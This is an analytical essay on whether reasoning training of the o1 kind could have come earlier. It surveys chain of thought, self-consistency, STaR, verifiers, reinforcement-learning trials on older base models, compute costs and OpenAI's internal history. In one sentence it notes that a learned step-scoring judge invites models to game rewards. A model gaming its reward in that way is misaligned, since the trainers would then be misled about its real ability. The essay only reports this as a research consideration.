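*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) added majority voting over the answers from many chains of thought. The method needed no further training, verifier or human labels, and it beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on all four models tested. Each chain was a few short sentences, written by models that had not been trained to reason at length.

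DeepMind's AlphaCode, also from 2022, applied the same approach to competitive programming on a much larger scale. It wrote thousands of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further tests written by another model, and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a 300-million-parameter version with a million attempts per problem beat a version with 100 times its training compute and 1,000 attempts. Making a thousand times as many attempts therefore made up for having at least 100 times less training compute, on a task where tests could reject most bad answers.

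### An exchange rate, published in 2023

By July 2023 there was enough of this work to estimate how much inference compute could replace training compute in general. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied five techniques for Epoch AI, including AlphaZero's tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought. They expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute for most language tasks. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or can be split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more inference could replace about a hundredfold increase. If solutions are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm, 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace a training increase of 1,000 to 10,000 times. They had seen this largest tradeoff only in programming and formal mathematics.

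Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments, and found that the rate at which inference can replace training depends on how well the agent plays. Weak agents needed about 40 times more inference to replace a tenfold increase in training. For agents near perfect play, about 13 times more inference could replace a fortyfold increase in training. Villalobos and Atkinson also warned that combining techniques would usually bring less than the sum of the separate gains.

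Their conclusion, written more than a year before o1, reads like a forecast of it. They wrote that, on some tasks, a model like GPT-4 should be able to simulate a model larger than any in existence by using extra inference. They expected public models to stay relatively cheap to run, because inference is the main cost when a company serves millions of users, and more capable, expensive versions to exist on a small scale.

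The estimate for ordinary language tasks held up fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, later checked it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, one group of models needed about 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000, or a fourteenth as many. (MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but its own token counts give 14.) The difference in compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens, since a model trained with more compute is usually larger and uses more compute per token.

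A competitor who read Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023 would have learned only half of the approach behind o1. They discussed ways of using more compute to run a finished model, but didn't consider training a model to make better use of that compute. They also doubted that many economically relevant tasks would have solutions that are easy to check, although they allowed for a few important exceptions.

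### Training a model on its own reasoning

The closest early relative of reasoning training is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in *STaR* in March 2022. They prompted GPT-J, a public 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept only the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write a new set. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

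A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this loop. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answers to the questions it had missed and prompted it to generate reasoning that led to those answers. They added this reasoning to the training set as if the model had produced it without seeing the answers.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) |
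|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for the answer | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| A chain-of-thought prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, it nearly doubled the score of direct fine-tuning but still got almost nine questions in ten wrong. Five months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had reached 20.6% with a GPT-3 model of similar size that imitated human solutions and used a calculator, before they added a verifier. STaR didn't use GSM8K's human solutions, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the methods, but a developer choosing by score would have had little reason to pick STaR.

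Zelikman and colleagues had already written down the policy gradient that reasoning training uses, but without a baseline. Without one, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient, so discarding them has the same effect. They described their method, STaR, as an approximation to this policy gradient objective because it used the model's most probable output instead of random samples and made several updates on the same data. They left a closer study of the link with reinforcement learning to later work.

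STaR also reported that sampling more randomly, to collect more correct answers, made the trained models worse. More of the correct answers came from bad reasoning, which the models then learned. On arithmetic, their working eventually became meaningless. This result was a reason to avoid random sampling, yet R1-Zero later learned successfully from 16 random attempts at each question. STaR also reported that the starting model must do better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

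Running a program is a stricter check than comparing its final answer with a list. In 2022, Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues had language models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. Davidson and colleagues describe one comparison in which a small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% after it learned from a larger model's unchecked solutions. It rose to 38.2% instead when a Python interpreter had first removed the wrong solutions, which more than doubled the gain.

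*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared rewarding a model's final answer with rewarding its individual steps. Rewarding final answers produced correct answers with few human labels. Rewarding steps, or an approximation of this, helped when the reasoning itself had to be right. Uesato and colleagues' general rule was to reward outcomes wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to reward the process elsewhere. DeepSeek later followed nearly the same rule with R1-Zero.

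In OpenAI's next widely read paper on the subject, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people judge about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions, and trained a verifier on these judgements. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this verifier did about 8 percentage points better than one trained on final answers, an improvement equivalent to using roughly eight times as much pretraining compute. The additional training took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, but the labelling must have taken thousands of hours. As in the 2021 paper, the gain came from improving the verifier rather than the solver.

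*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that the next advance did not depend on expensive human labels for each step, because a model that scores steps is itself a learned judge and so brings back the gaming that checkable final answers had removed. A competitor could easily have concluded otherwise, and the point was still not obvious after o1 came out. The 2025 forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* first assumed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would amount to rewarding the process, a claim its author later withdrew.

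DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, came out in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Competitors could see from its five-point gain on MATH that reinforcement learning modestly improved a small model.

### An estimate of the slack, nine months before o1

A survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023 is the nearest thing to an advance measurement of the slack. They collected techniques that improve a model after pretraining and estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. They usually looked for a small model that beat a larger one when only the small model used the technique, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than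 1% as much as the original run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | about 0.05% | 200× |
| A verifier trained on judgements of each step | about 8 more | about 0.001% | no change |
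| AlphaCode's methods for choosing programs | about 6 | about 0.45% | under 2× |
| Fine-tuning on self-written, checked puzzles | over 22 | about 0.04% | no change |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, with majority voting | over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | about 10% | over 16× to over 64× |

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that these figures need a lot of caution. They ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does best. A figure can also be large because the benchmark hardly responds to more pretraining, which makes any other improvement look enormous. When they fitted a straight line to the results for cleaned text with voting, they got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, and they took estimates that high as a sign that the line was wrong. They expected diminishing returns from combining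 techniques but said they had too little data to measure them.

The survey also partly guards against hindsight, because its authors chose the techniques before anyone outside the developers knew about o1. Its summary table has 16 entries, including web browsing, retrieval from a database, tree search and programs that run a model as an agent. Only one entry, the programming puzzles, has the structure of reasoning training. Nothing in the table suggests that it would matter more than the others, and reinforcement learning from human preferences had a far higher estimate, over 3,900 on following instructions.

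Davidson and colleagues predicted that a model like GPT-4 might become significantly more capable in certain areas, with only minor changes, if researchers kept finding such techniques. They thought voting and best-of-N might be one-time gains, and saw more room for improvement in tools, prompts, agents and training data written by models. Reasoning training is closest to the last of these, but they didn't single it out.

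### Parts, combination and payoff

People who say that o1 contained nothing new may be making any of three different claims.

The weakest claim, that the parts were public, is clearly true. By the end of 2022, published papers had covered sampling many solutions and choosing one, writing out a chain of thought, voting among answers, training on a model's own correct chains, and the choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps. The policy gradient was much older. Only GRPO came later, and it probably wasn't essential.

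A stronger claim, that the combination of these ideas was also public, is mostly true of the training half. STaR described a rough form of reasoning training in March 2022, and DeepSeekMath described a fuller one in February 2024. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* states that chain of thought, even with reinforcement learning, "is not a new technology". But none of these papers described a model that learned from reward to write far longer chains and then kept improving as it was given more tokens. Cobbe and colleagues limited their solutions to 400 tokens, while DeepSeek initially allowed R1-Zero 32,768.

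The strongest claim is that the payoff at scale was public, and it has more support for inference than for reasoning training. Villalobos and Atkinson had published rough exchange rates between training and inference compute. Later evidence broadly supports them, although they were rules of thumb for a mixture of techniques. Even in January 2025, *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no universal law relating inference compute to performance, because the methods differ so much and the results depend on the difficulty of the question and the accuracy of the feedback. For reasoning training, the published gains were five points on each of two mathematics benchmarks and more on questions of everyday knowledge, all on models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. No paper in this record plotted accuracy against the compute spent on reasoning training, as OpenAI's chart did in September 2024.

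Forecasts are weak evidence of whether outsiders expected the payoff. The forum post notes that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved only about a year closer, to mid-2031, when OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. The post suggests that forecasters had already allowed for some of the gain. But the forecast had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year shift is hard to tell from noise, and a date for AGI is a poor measure of what people expected from one technique.

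The record therefore supports the claim about the parts and most of the claim about the combination, but only the half of the payoff claim that concerns inference. At the end of 2023, published work gave a well-funded developer good reasons to try reasoning training on a large model, but no reason to expect a gain as large as the one OpenAI announced nine months later.

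## Could reasoning training have worked earlier?

Besides the published ideas, a developer who tried reasoning training in 2023 would have needed compute for the reinforcement learning, a base model good enough to learn from its own correct answers, room for long chains of thought, and questions with checkable answers.

### What the reinforcement learning cost

Epoch AI puts the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, worth about $1 million. That is roughly 20% of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 175 billion parameters, about 300 billion tokens, and 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, R1's reinforcement learning took about twice as much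 compute as GPT-3's pretraining and about 3% as much as GPT-4's.

Epoch AI's figure is probably too high because it is based on the model generating about 2 trillion tokens during this stage. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, with a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the other 2,200. Even if every attempt had reached its cap, the total would have been about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed. R1's later rounds added more tokens, but the last of them ran for only 1,700 steps.

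The same exercise on GPT-3 itself would have taken about 5% of the compute used to pretrain the model. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so 5.3 million attempts could have produced at most 11 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Two other companies reported even smaller runs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Meta model it started from. Microsoft used under 10^20 FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Both models score well on benchmarks, but they are weak evidence that such small runs would have worked in 2022 or 2023, because before the reinforcement learning Nvidia trained its model on text written by R1, and Microsoft used text written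 by OpenAI's o3-mini. Imitating good chains of thought can supply most of the ability, as DeepSeek's Dev3 showed, but the first developer to try reasoning training had no such chains to copy.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the reinforcement learning stage was enough for huge gains. He may have meant the numbers only as an illustration, and they leave out research costs. Epoch AI notes that a developer may need many parallel experiments to find which problems and reward schemes work, and that these could cost far more than the final run. Even so, by 2023 leading developers were already spending tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model, so a well-funded one could have afforded the final run and a good number of failures.

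### Trials on older and weaker base models

The base model is a harder requirement to judge. The most useful trials are in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied one simple recipe to ten open base models. The recipe used GRPO, about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and a reward for correct answers only. Training started directly from the base model, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The oldest of the ten models was Mistral-7B, released in 2023.

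The table gives the scores of six of the models before and after training. The AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts at each question.

| Base model | Released | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (high-school competitions) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2024 | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
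| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2024 | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2025 | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |

Mistral-7B gained 54 points on grade-school problems and essentially nothing on the AIME, the exam on which o1 and R1-Zero had their best-known results. Some of the grade-school gain probably came from learning to answer the question and then stop, which base models do badly, so it overstates the improvement in reasoning. Mistral-7B also learned to write longer answers, but Zeng and colleagues found that many of these were gibberish in a mixture of languages, and they saw no increase in checking or backtracking.

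The difficulty of the training questions mattered greatly. On the hardest set, Mistral-7B rarely found a correct answer, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Its answers grew longer while its accuracy stayed low, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, did best on the hardest set. A developer in 2023 who tried competition problems on a weak model would have seen training fail and might reasonably have blamed the method.

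Two other findings suggest that an early attempt would have gone worse than it needed to. Zeng and colleagues found that a reward for putting the answer in the required format, a natural thing to add, made training collapse on Llama-3.1-8B because it penalized correct answers in the wrong format. They also tested the usual approach before R1, which was to train the base model to imitate short human-style solutions before applying reinforcement learning. The imitation stage gave Mistral-Small-24B an early boost but lowered its final accuracy, and more imitation lowered it further. The model also checked its work less often than the one that had skipped this stage.

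This trial probably understates what a leading developer could have achieved in 2023, because the best models then were far larger than Mistral-7B and could already solve some problems it never solved. The trial still shows that reasoning training on a 2023 base model could bring large gains on easy problems and none on hard ones.

### A stalled model and four habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why some base models improve with training and others stall. They trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and went through identical training, but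 Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four behaviors: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before any reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely showed them. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them but still rarely backtracked, which suggests that size alone would not have produced backtracking.

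Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions that showed these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Placeholder text of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. So the model needed examples of how to search, and extra length or correct answers could not replace them.

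They got the same result with more general material. They selected web pages about mathematics that showed the habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again matched Qwen, while a control set without the habits helped little. Such examples are scarce in ordinary pretraining data. Backtracking and checking appeared infrequently in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections.

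These results are mixed evidence for slack. An unmodified base model from 2022 or 2023 would probably have stalled as Llama did, because its pretraining data contained few examples of the habits. But developers could have supplied more. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write the Countdown examples, but people could have written them, since 8.3 million tokens is only about 6 million words. Developers didn't know that a model needed such examples, and no published work before 2024 had isolated that need as clearly as this experiment did.

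### Was the ability already in the base model?

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, then sampling an old model many times would show roughly how much the training could have improved it. But if reinforcement learning can also create new abilities, even a model that failed on every sample might have improved.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of problems that base models and their trained versions solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

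For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 60 problems on a 100-problem test and no chance on the other 40. Training raises its success rate to 50% on 40 of the 60 but reduces it to zero on the remaining 20. With one attempt per problem, training makes the model much more useful, raising its average score from 3% to 20%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all 60, but the trained model would solve only 40 because it can no longer solve the other 20.

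Lucky guesses don't seem to explain much of the base models' coverage. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They also found only small differences among six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, which dates from 2017. This is further evidence that reasoning training could have worked before GRPO.

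Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. They contrasted it with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. A version of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's outputs scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model.

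Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Zeng and colleagues found that their trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128, and argued that training had improved the reasoning itself. Training may have added a missing skill, since the model almost never checked its work before training and did so in about half its answers afterwards. But Llama-3.1-8B also learned to check its work more often, and its base model still overtook it in the tests by Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model when the questions follow a planned sequence.

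The most detailed study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The average score of a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. At 256 attempts the advantage had disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would predict, with coverage of 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model.

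Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side, using the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model. This shows that training led to better choices at a small number of points, a benefit that comparing coverage alone misses. The researchers noted that it doesn't prove training created solutions the base model could never have found.

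### Getting the gain without training

If the ability is already there, a simple trick might bring it out, and developers could have had the gain years earlier without reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried several such tricks.

One approach is to change a few words. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), used the word "Wait" to make a model reason for longer. Zhang and colleagues tested similar rules on their untrained base model and found that forcing "Wait" after certain passages cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model used the word almost six times per answer, but it did so where a check was useful, and a fixed rule couldn't identify those places. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%, achieving about 35% of the full gain.

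Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a more principled method called power sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Power sampling raises these probabilities to a power, usually 4, and rescales them, which makes the most likely answers even more likely. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the fourth power gives the first one about 61%. Computing this for every possible answer is impossible, so the program generates one answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. The method needs no training data and no checker. It assumes that a base model's more probable answers are more often correct. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, say a growing body of evidence supports this.

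Karan and Du reported that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH and could beat it on programming problems unlike those in GRPO's training. If that holds generally, anyone with a base model and enough inference compute could have had a large part of the gain from reinforcement learning. The original method was too slow for practical use, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 tests.

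The result weakened on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling raised three base models' scores on MATH by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but scores after reinforcement learning were 8 to 12 points higher still. On the AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. They also cite a 2026 paper by Abiel Talwar and colleagues, which found that ordinary best-of-N recovers most of what power sampling achieves.

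In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the base model already tended to do. Zhang and colleagues count the paper among the studies suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly brings out solutions the base model could already find.

None of these experiments used a base model from 2022, so they support only the limited conclusion that the slack in an old model depended on how often it was already right, whichever side is right about new ability. Models could improve on problems they solved occasionally, though on hard problems most of that gain required training. On problems a model never solved, nobody has shown that reinforcement learning alone reliably helps, and Mistral-7B's results suggest that it doesn't.

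### Long answers, prices and checkable questions

A model's length limit covers the question and the answer together, so its chain of thought has to fit within it. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, one-sixteenth of R1-Zero's first cap of 32,768. GPT-4 launched with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a more expensive version with 32,768.

Much of the gain is possible with shorter answers, however. Zeng and colleagues more than tripled DeepSeek-Math-7B's average score while its answers grew from about 300 tokens to just over 1,200, which would have fitted within GPT-3's context limit. Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the trained model's answers averaged about 6,500. Context limits would therefore have ruled out the hardest problems for GPT-3, but not for GPT-4.

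Price limited products more than research. When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI charged 12 cents per 1,000 output tokens for the version with the longer context limit. A 10,000-token answer would have cost $1.20, compared with 6 cents for an ordinary 500-token answer. Eighteen months later, o1-preview cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, or 60 cents for the same 10,000-token answer. Few people would pay $1.20 for an answer to a casual question, but many businesses would pay it for a fix to a difficult software bug. Training was affordable even at retail prices. Generating 5.3 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would have cost about $6.4 million at 12 cents per 1,000, and OpenAI would have paid only its own costs.

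Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 gained little when users asked it to think for longer, and that better prompts brought sharply diminishing returns. The price of a long answer therefore mattered only after someone had trained a model to make use of the extra length.

Problems with checkable answers were available early. GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021, and Zeng and colleagues needed only about 8,000 problems from them. Programming exercises with test cases were also common. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check and the pretraining data already contains plenty of relevant knowledge. Mathematics and programming met both conditions by 2022, while video editing, Epoch AI's counterexample, still met neither in 2025. Developers had enough suitable problems to start using the method, though the supply limited how far they could extend it.

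### Why newer base models are tainted evidence

Most trials of reasoning training use base models from 2024 or later, which may have learned to reason partly from other models. The web now contains much text written by language models, including worked solutions, and some of it reached DeepSeek's pretraining data. Some developers also deliberately add synthetic text, which models generate for use in training. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reflective behavior of Qwen-2.5's base models to extensive synthetic data in pretraining. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 on the output of reasoning models, because that version did so well on the 2025 AIME.

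A small amount of text may be enough. The 8.3 million tokens that substantially changed Llama-3.2-3B are less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. The comparison is loose because Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on those tokens all at once at the end of its pretraining, where they would have had more effect than if they had been scattered through trillions of tokens.

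*Base Models Can Reason by Taking a Cue from Training Data* (Sophie Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a short opening drawn from the training data, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. "Alright" may work because Qwen3's pretraining data included chains of thought from earlier reasoning models that began with the word, so it prompts the model to continue in the same style. In that case, the base model's hidden reasoning ability would come partly from those earlier models, and success with Qwen3 wouldn't show that a similar opening would have worked on GPT-3.

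Base models trained on reasoning text will seem to have had the ability to reason already, and reinforcement learning will appear to add little. This also weakens the broader inference from R1-Zero. DeepSeek's base model had a data cutoff in July 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have learned from o1's answers on the web. But it could have learned from two years of output by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors, which wasn't available to any base model from early 2022.

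### The clean test

Settling this would require applying modern reasoning training to a base model frozen in 2022 or 2023 and measuring the gain. The result would be informative under several conditions.

- The base model should be as large as the leading models of its time. A 7-billion-parameter model can show that the method works at all, but not what OpenAI or Google could have done with it.
- No text from a later model should enter the training. If the base model needs examples of checking and backtracking, people should write them.
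- The training questions should be ones that were available at the time, arranged from easy to hard so that the model gets some right at every stage.
- The test questions should be newer than the base model, to rule out leaked answers.
- The comparison should be with the same base model after the best post-training of its day, including a good prompt and majority voting. Comparing it with the raw base model would inflate the gain.

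The trial of Mistral-7B meets some of these conditions. Its training problems date from 2021, and Zeng and colleagues gave the model no examples from other models. But Mistral-7B is small, its pretraining ended after text from ChatGPT had begun to spread across the web, and the trial compared the trained model with the raw base model.

If a clean test on a leading 2022 model produced a large gain, it would show that the slack existed for about two years. If the model improved only on grade-school problems, that would mean there was some slack, but most of what o1 achieved needed better base models. If it did not improve at all, that would mean pretraining was the constraint and reasoning training arrived roughly when it first could. The experiment would use a recipe that researchers refined after 2024, so it would show what was possible, not what developers at the time would have known how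 to do.

An experiment that takes less compute would answer part of the question. A researcher could have the frozen model attempt each new problem several hundred times and count how many it solves at least once with valid reasoning. For GPT-3 on competition mathematics, the count would probably be close to zero. For GPT-4 it could be substantial, and on every problem that GPT-4 solved even once in a hundred attempts, reasoning training would have had a correct solution to reinforce in 2023. GPT-4's base model is the most important one to test, but only OpenAI can test it because OpenAI has never released it.

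## Why did the gains wait until 2024?

By 2023 most of the ideas had been published, and a well-funded developer could have paid for the reinforcement learning. To judge whether anyone neglected the opportunity, we would need to know what the leading laboratories were doing between 2021 and September 2024, but they published little about it. The evidence consists of interviews that OpenAI researchers gave after o1 succeeded, news reports citing unnamed sources, rumours and a few papers.

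### What OpenAI's researchers remember

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest dates, in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that OpenAI began experimenting with extra compute at inference in 2020, just after training GPT-3, and really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. Text on the internet mostly leaves out the thinking behind finished work, so a model would have to discover useful chains of thought for itself. DeepSeek's researchers later gave a similar reason for training R1-Zero without human solutions.

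OpenAI also had a team working on the task itself. Hunter Lightman joined the company in 2022 and worked on high-school competition mathematics. TechCrunch, in a report reposted by Mutesa Tech Link (2025), called the team MathGen, and another member, Alex Wei, confirmed the name to Scientific American. Soon after the release of o1, Lightman said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that his group had built several bespoke systems for mathematics. He had long doubted that a model that writes one token after another would ever go back and correct itself. He changed his mind when a model trained with the method behind o1 outscored all the bespoke systems and, when stuck, wrote that it should step back and find the right path.

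Noam Brown, who took part in the same interview, came from research on poker and other games, where programs play much better when they have time to think. He joined OpenAI in mid-2023 believing that ChatGPT answered too quickly. He and his colleagues tried several ways of getting a model to notice its own mistakes. Eventually they let it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and it began to check its work and backtrack. Lightman recalled that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the results improved whenever they did.

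Lightman told this as a joke, but it is the best first-hand evidence of neglect. Specialists working full-time on the problem had not tried a simple improvement until a colleague from a neighbouring field pressed for it. Brown, however, said that o1 came out of years of research that OpenAI's leaders kept funding even though much of it failed.

Ashvin Nair, who joined OpenAI in September 2022 and later moved to the coding company Cursor, said in Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that some of OpenAI's leaders had long believed in reinforcement learning, and that it started "really clicking" around 2023. His colleagues were persuaded when a fairly small model, after reinforcement learning, wrote unusually accurate reasoning and got mathematics scores that would otherwise have needed much more pretraining. By early 2024, he said, they could see that the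 method worked.

All of these people had a stake in o1 and were speaking after it succeeded, which tends to make a project's development look more straightforward than it was. But Lightman and Brown both volunteered their doubts and failures, and the date Nair gives fits with when Brown arrived.

### GPT-Zero, Q* and Strawberry

News reports name some of the people involved, though with less certainty. The Decoder summarised a report by The Information that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and compute for each answer. That agrees with McGrew's dates. TechCrunch reported that, after advances in 2023, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under the researcher Daniel Selsam, whose work contributed to o1. All Global News' *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, a reworded copy of the TechCrunch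 report, adds that two sources confirmed this and that o1 required a lot of skilled staff and computer chips.

Q* is the most famous of the names and the least reliable evidence. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that some people at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond, according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees about upcoming media reports without commenting on their accuracy. Outsiders then guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, with A*, a search algorithm.

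Strawberry was OpenAI's internal name for o1. Metz (2024) reported this for Bloomberg on the day of the release, and Brown and Lightman later confirmed it. That the same project had earlier been called Q* is a rumour, which The Million Dollar Way's *oI -- OpenAI Update* (2025) attributes to "leaked information". If it is true, OpenAI had something worth arguing about by November 2023. Nair's account also gives 2023 and does not depend on the rumour.

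### Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic

DeepMind had the most experience of combining reinforcement learning with search. A forum post from November 2023, _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs_, noted that the company was working on AlphaGo-style tree search for its Gemini models. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning to a language model and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. The checking was nearly perfect, but it worked only for mathematics that somebody had translated into Lean.

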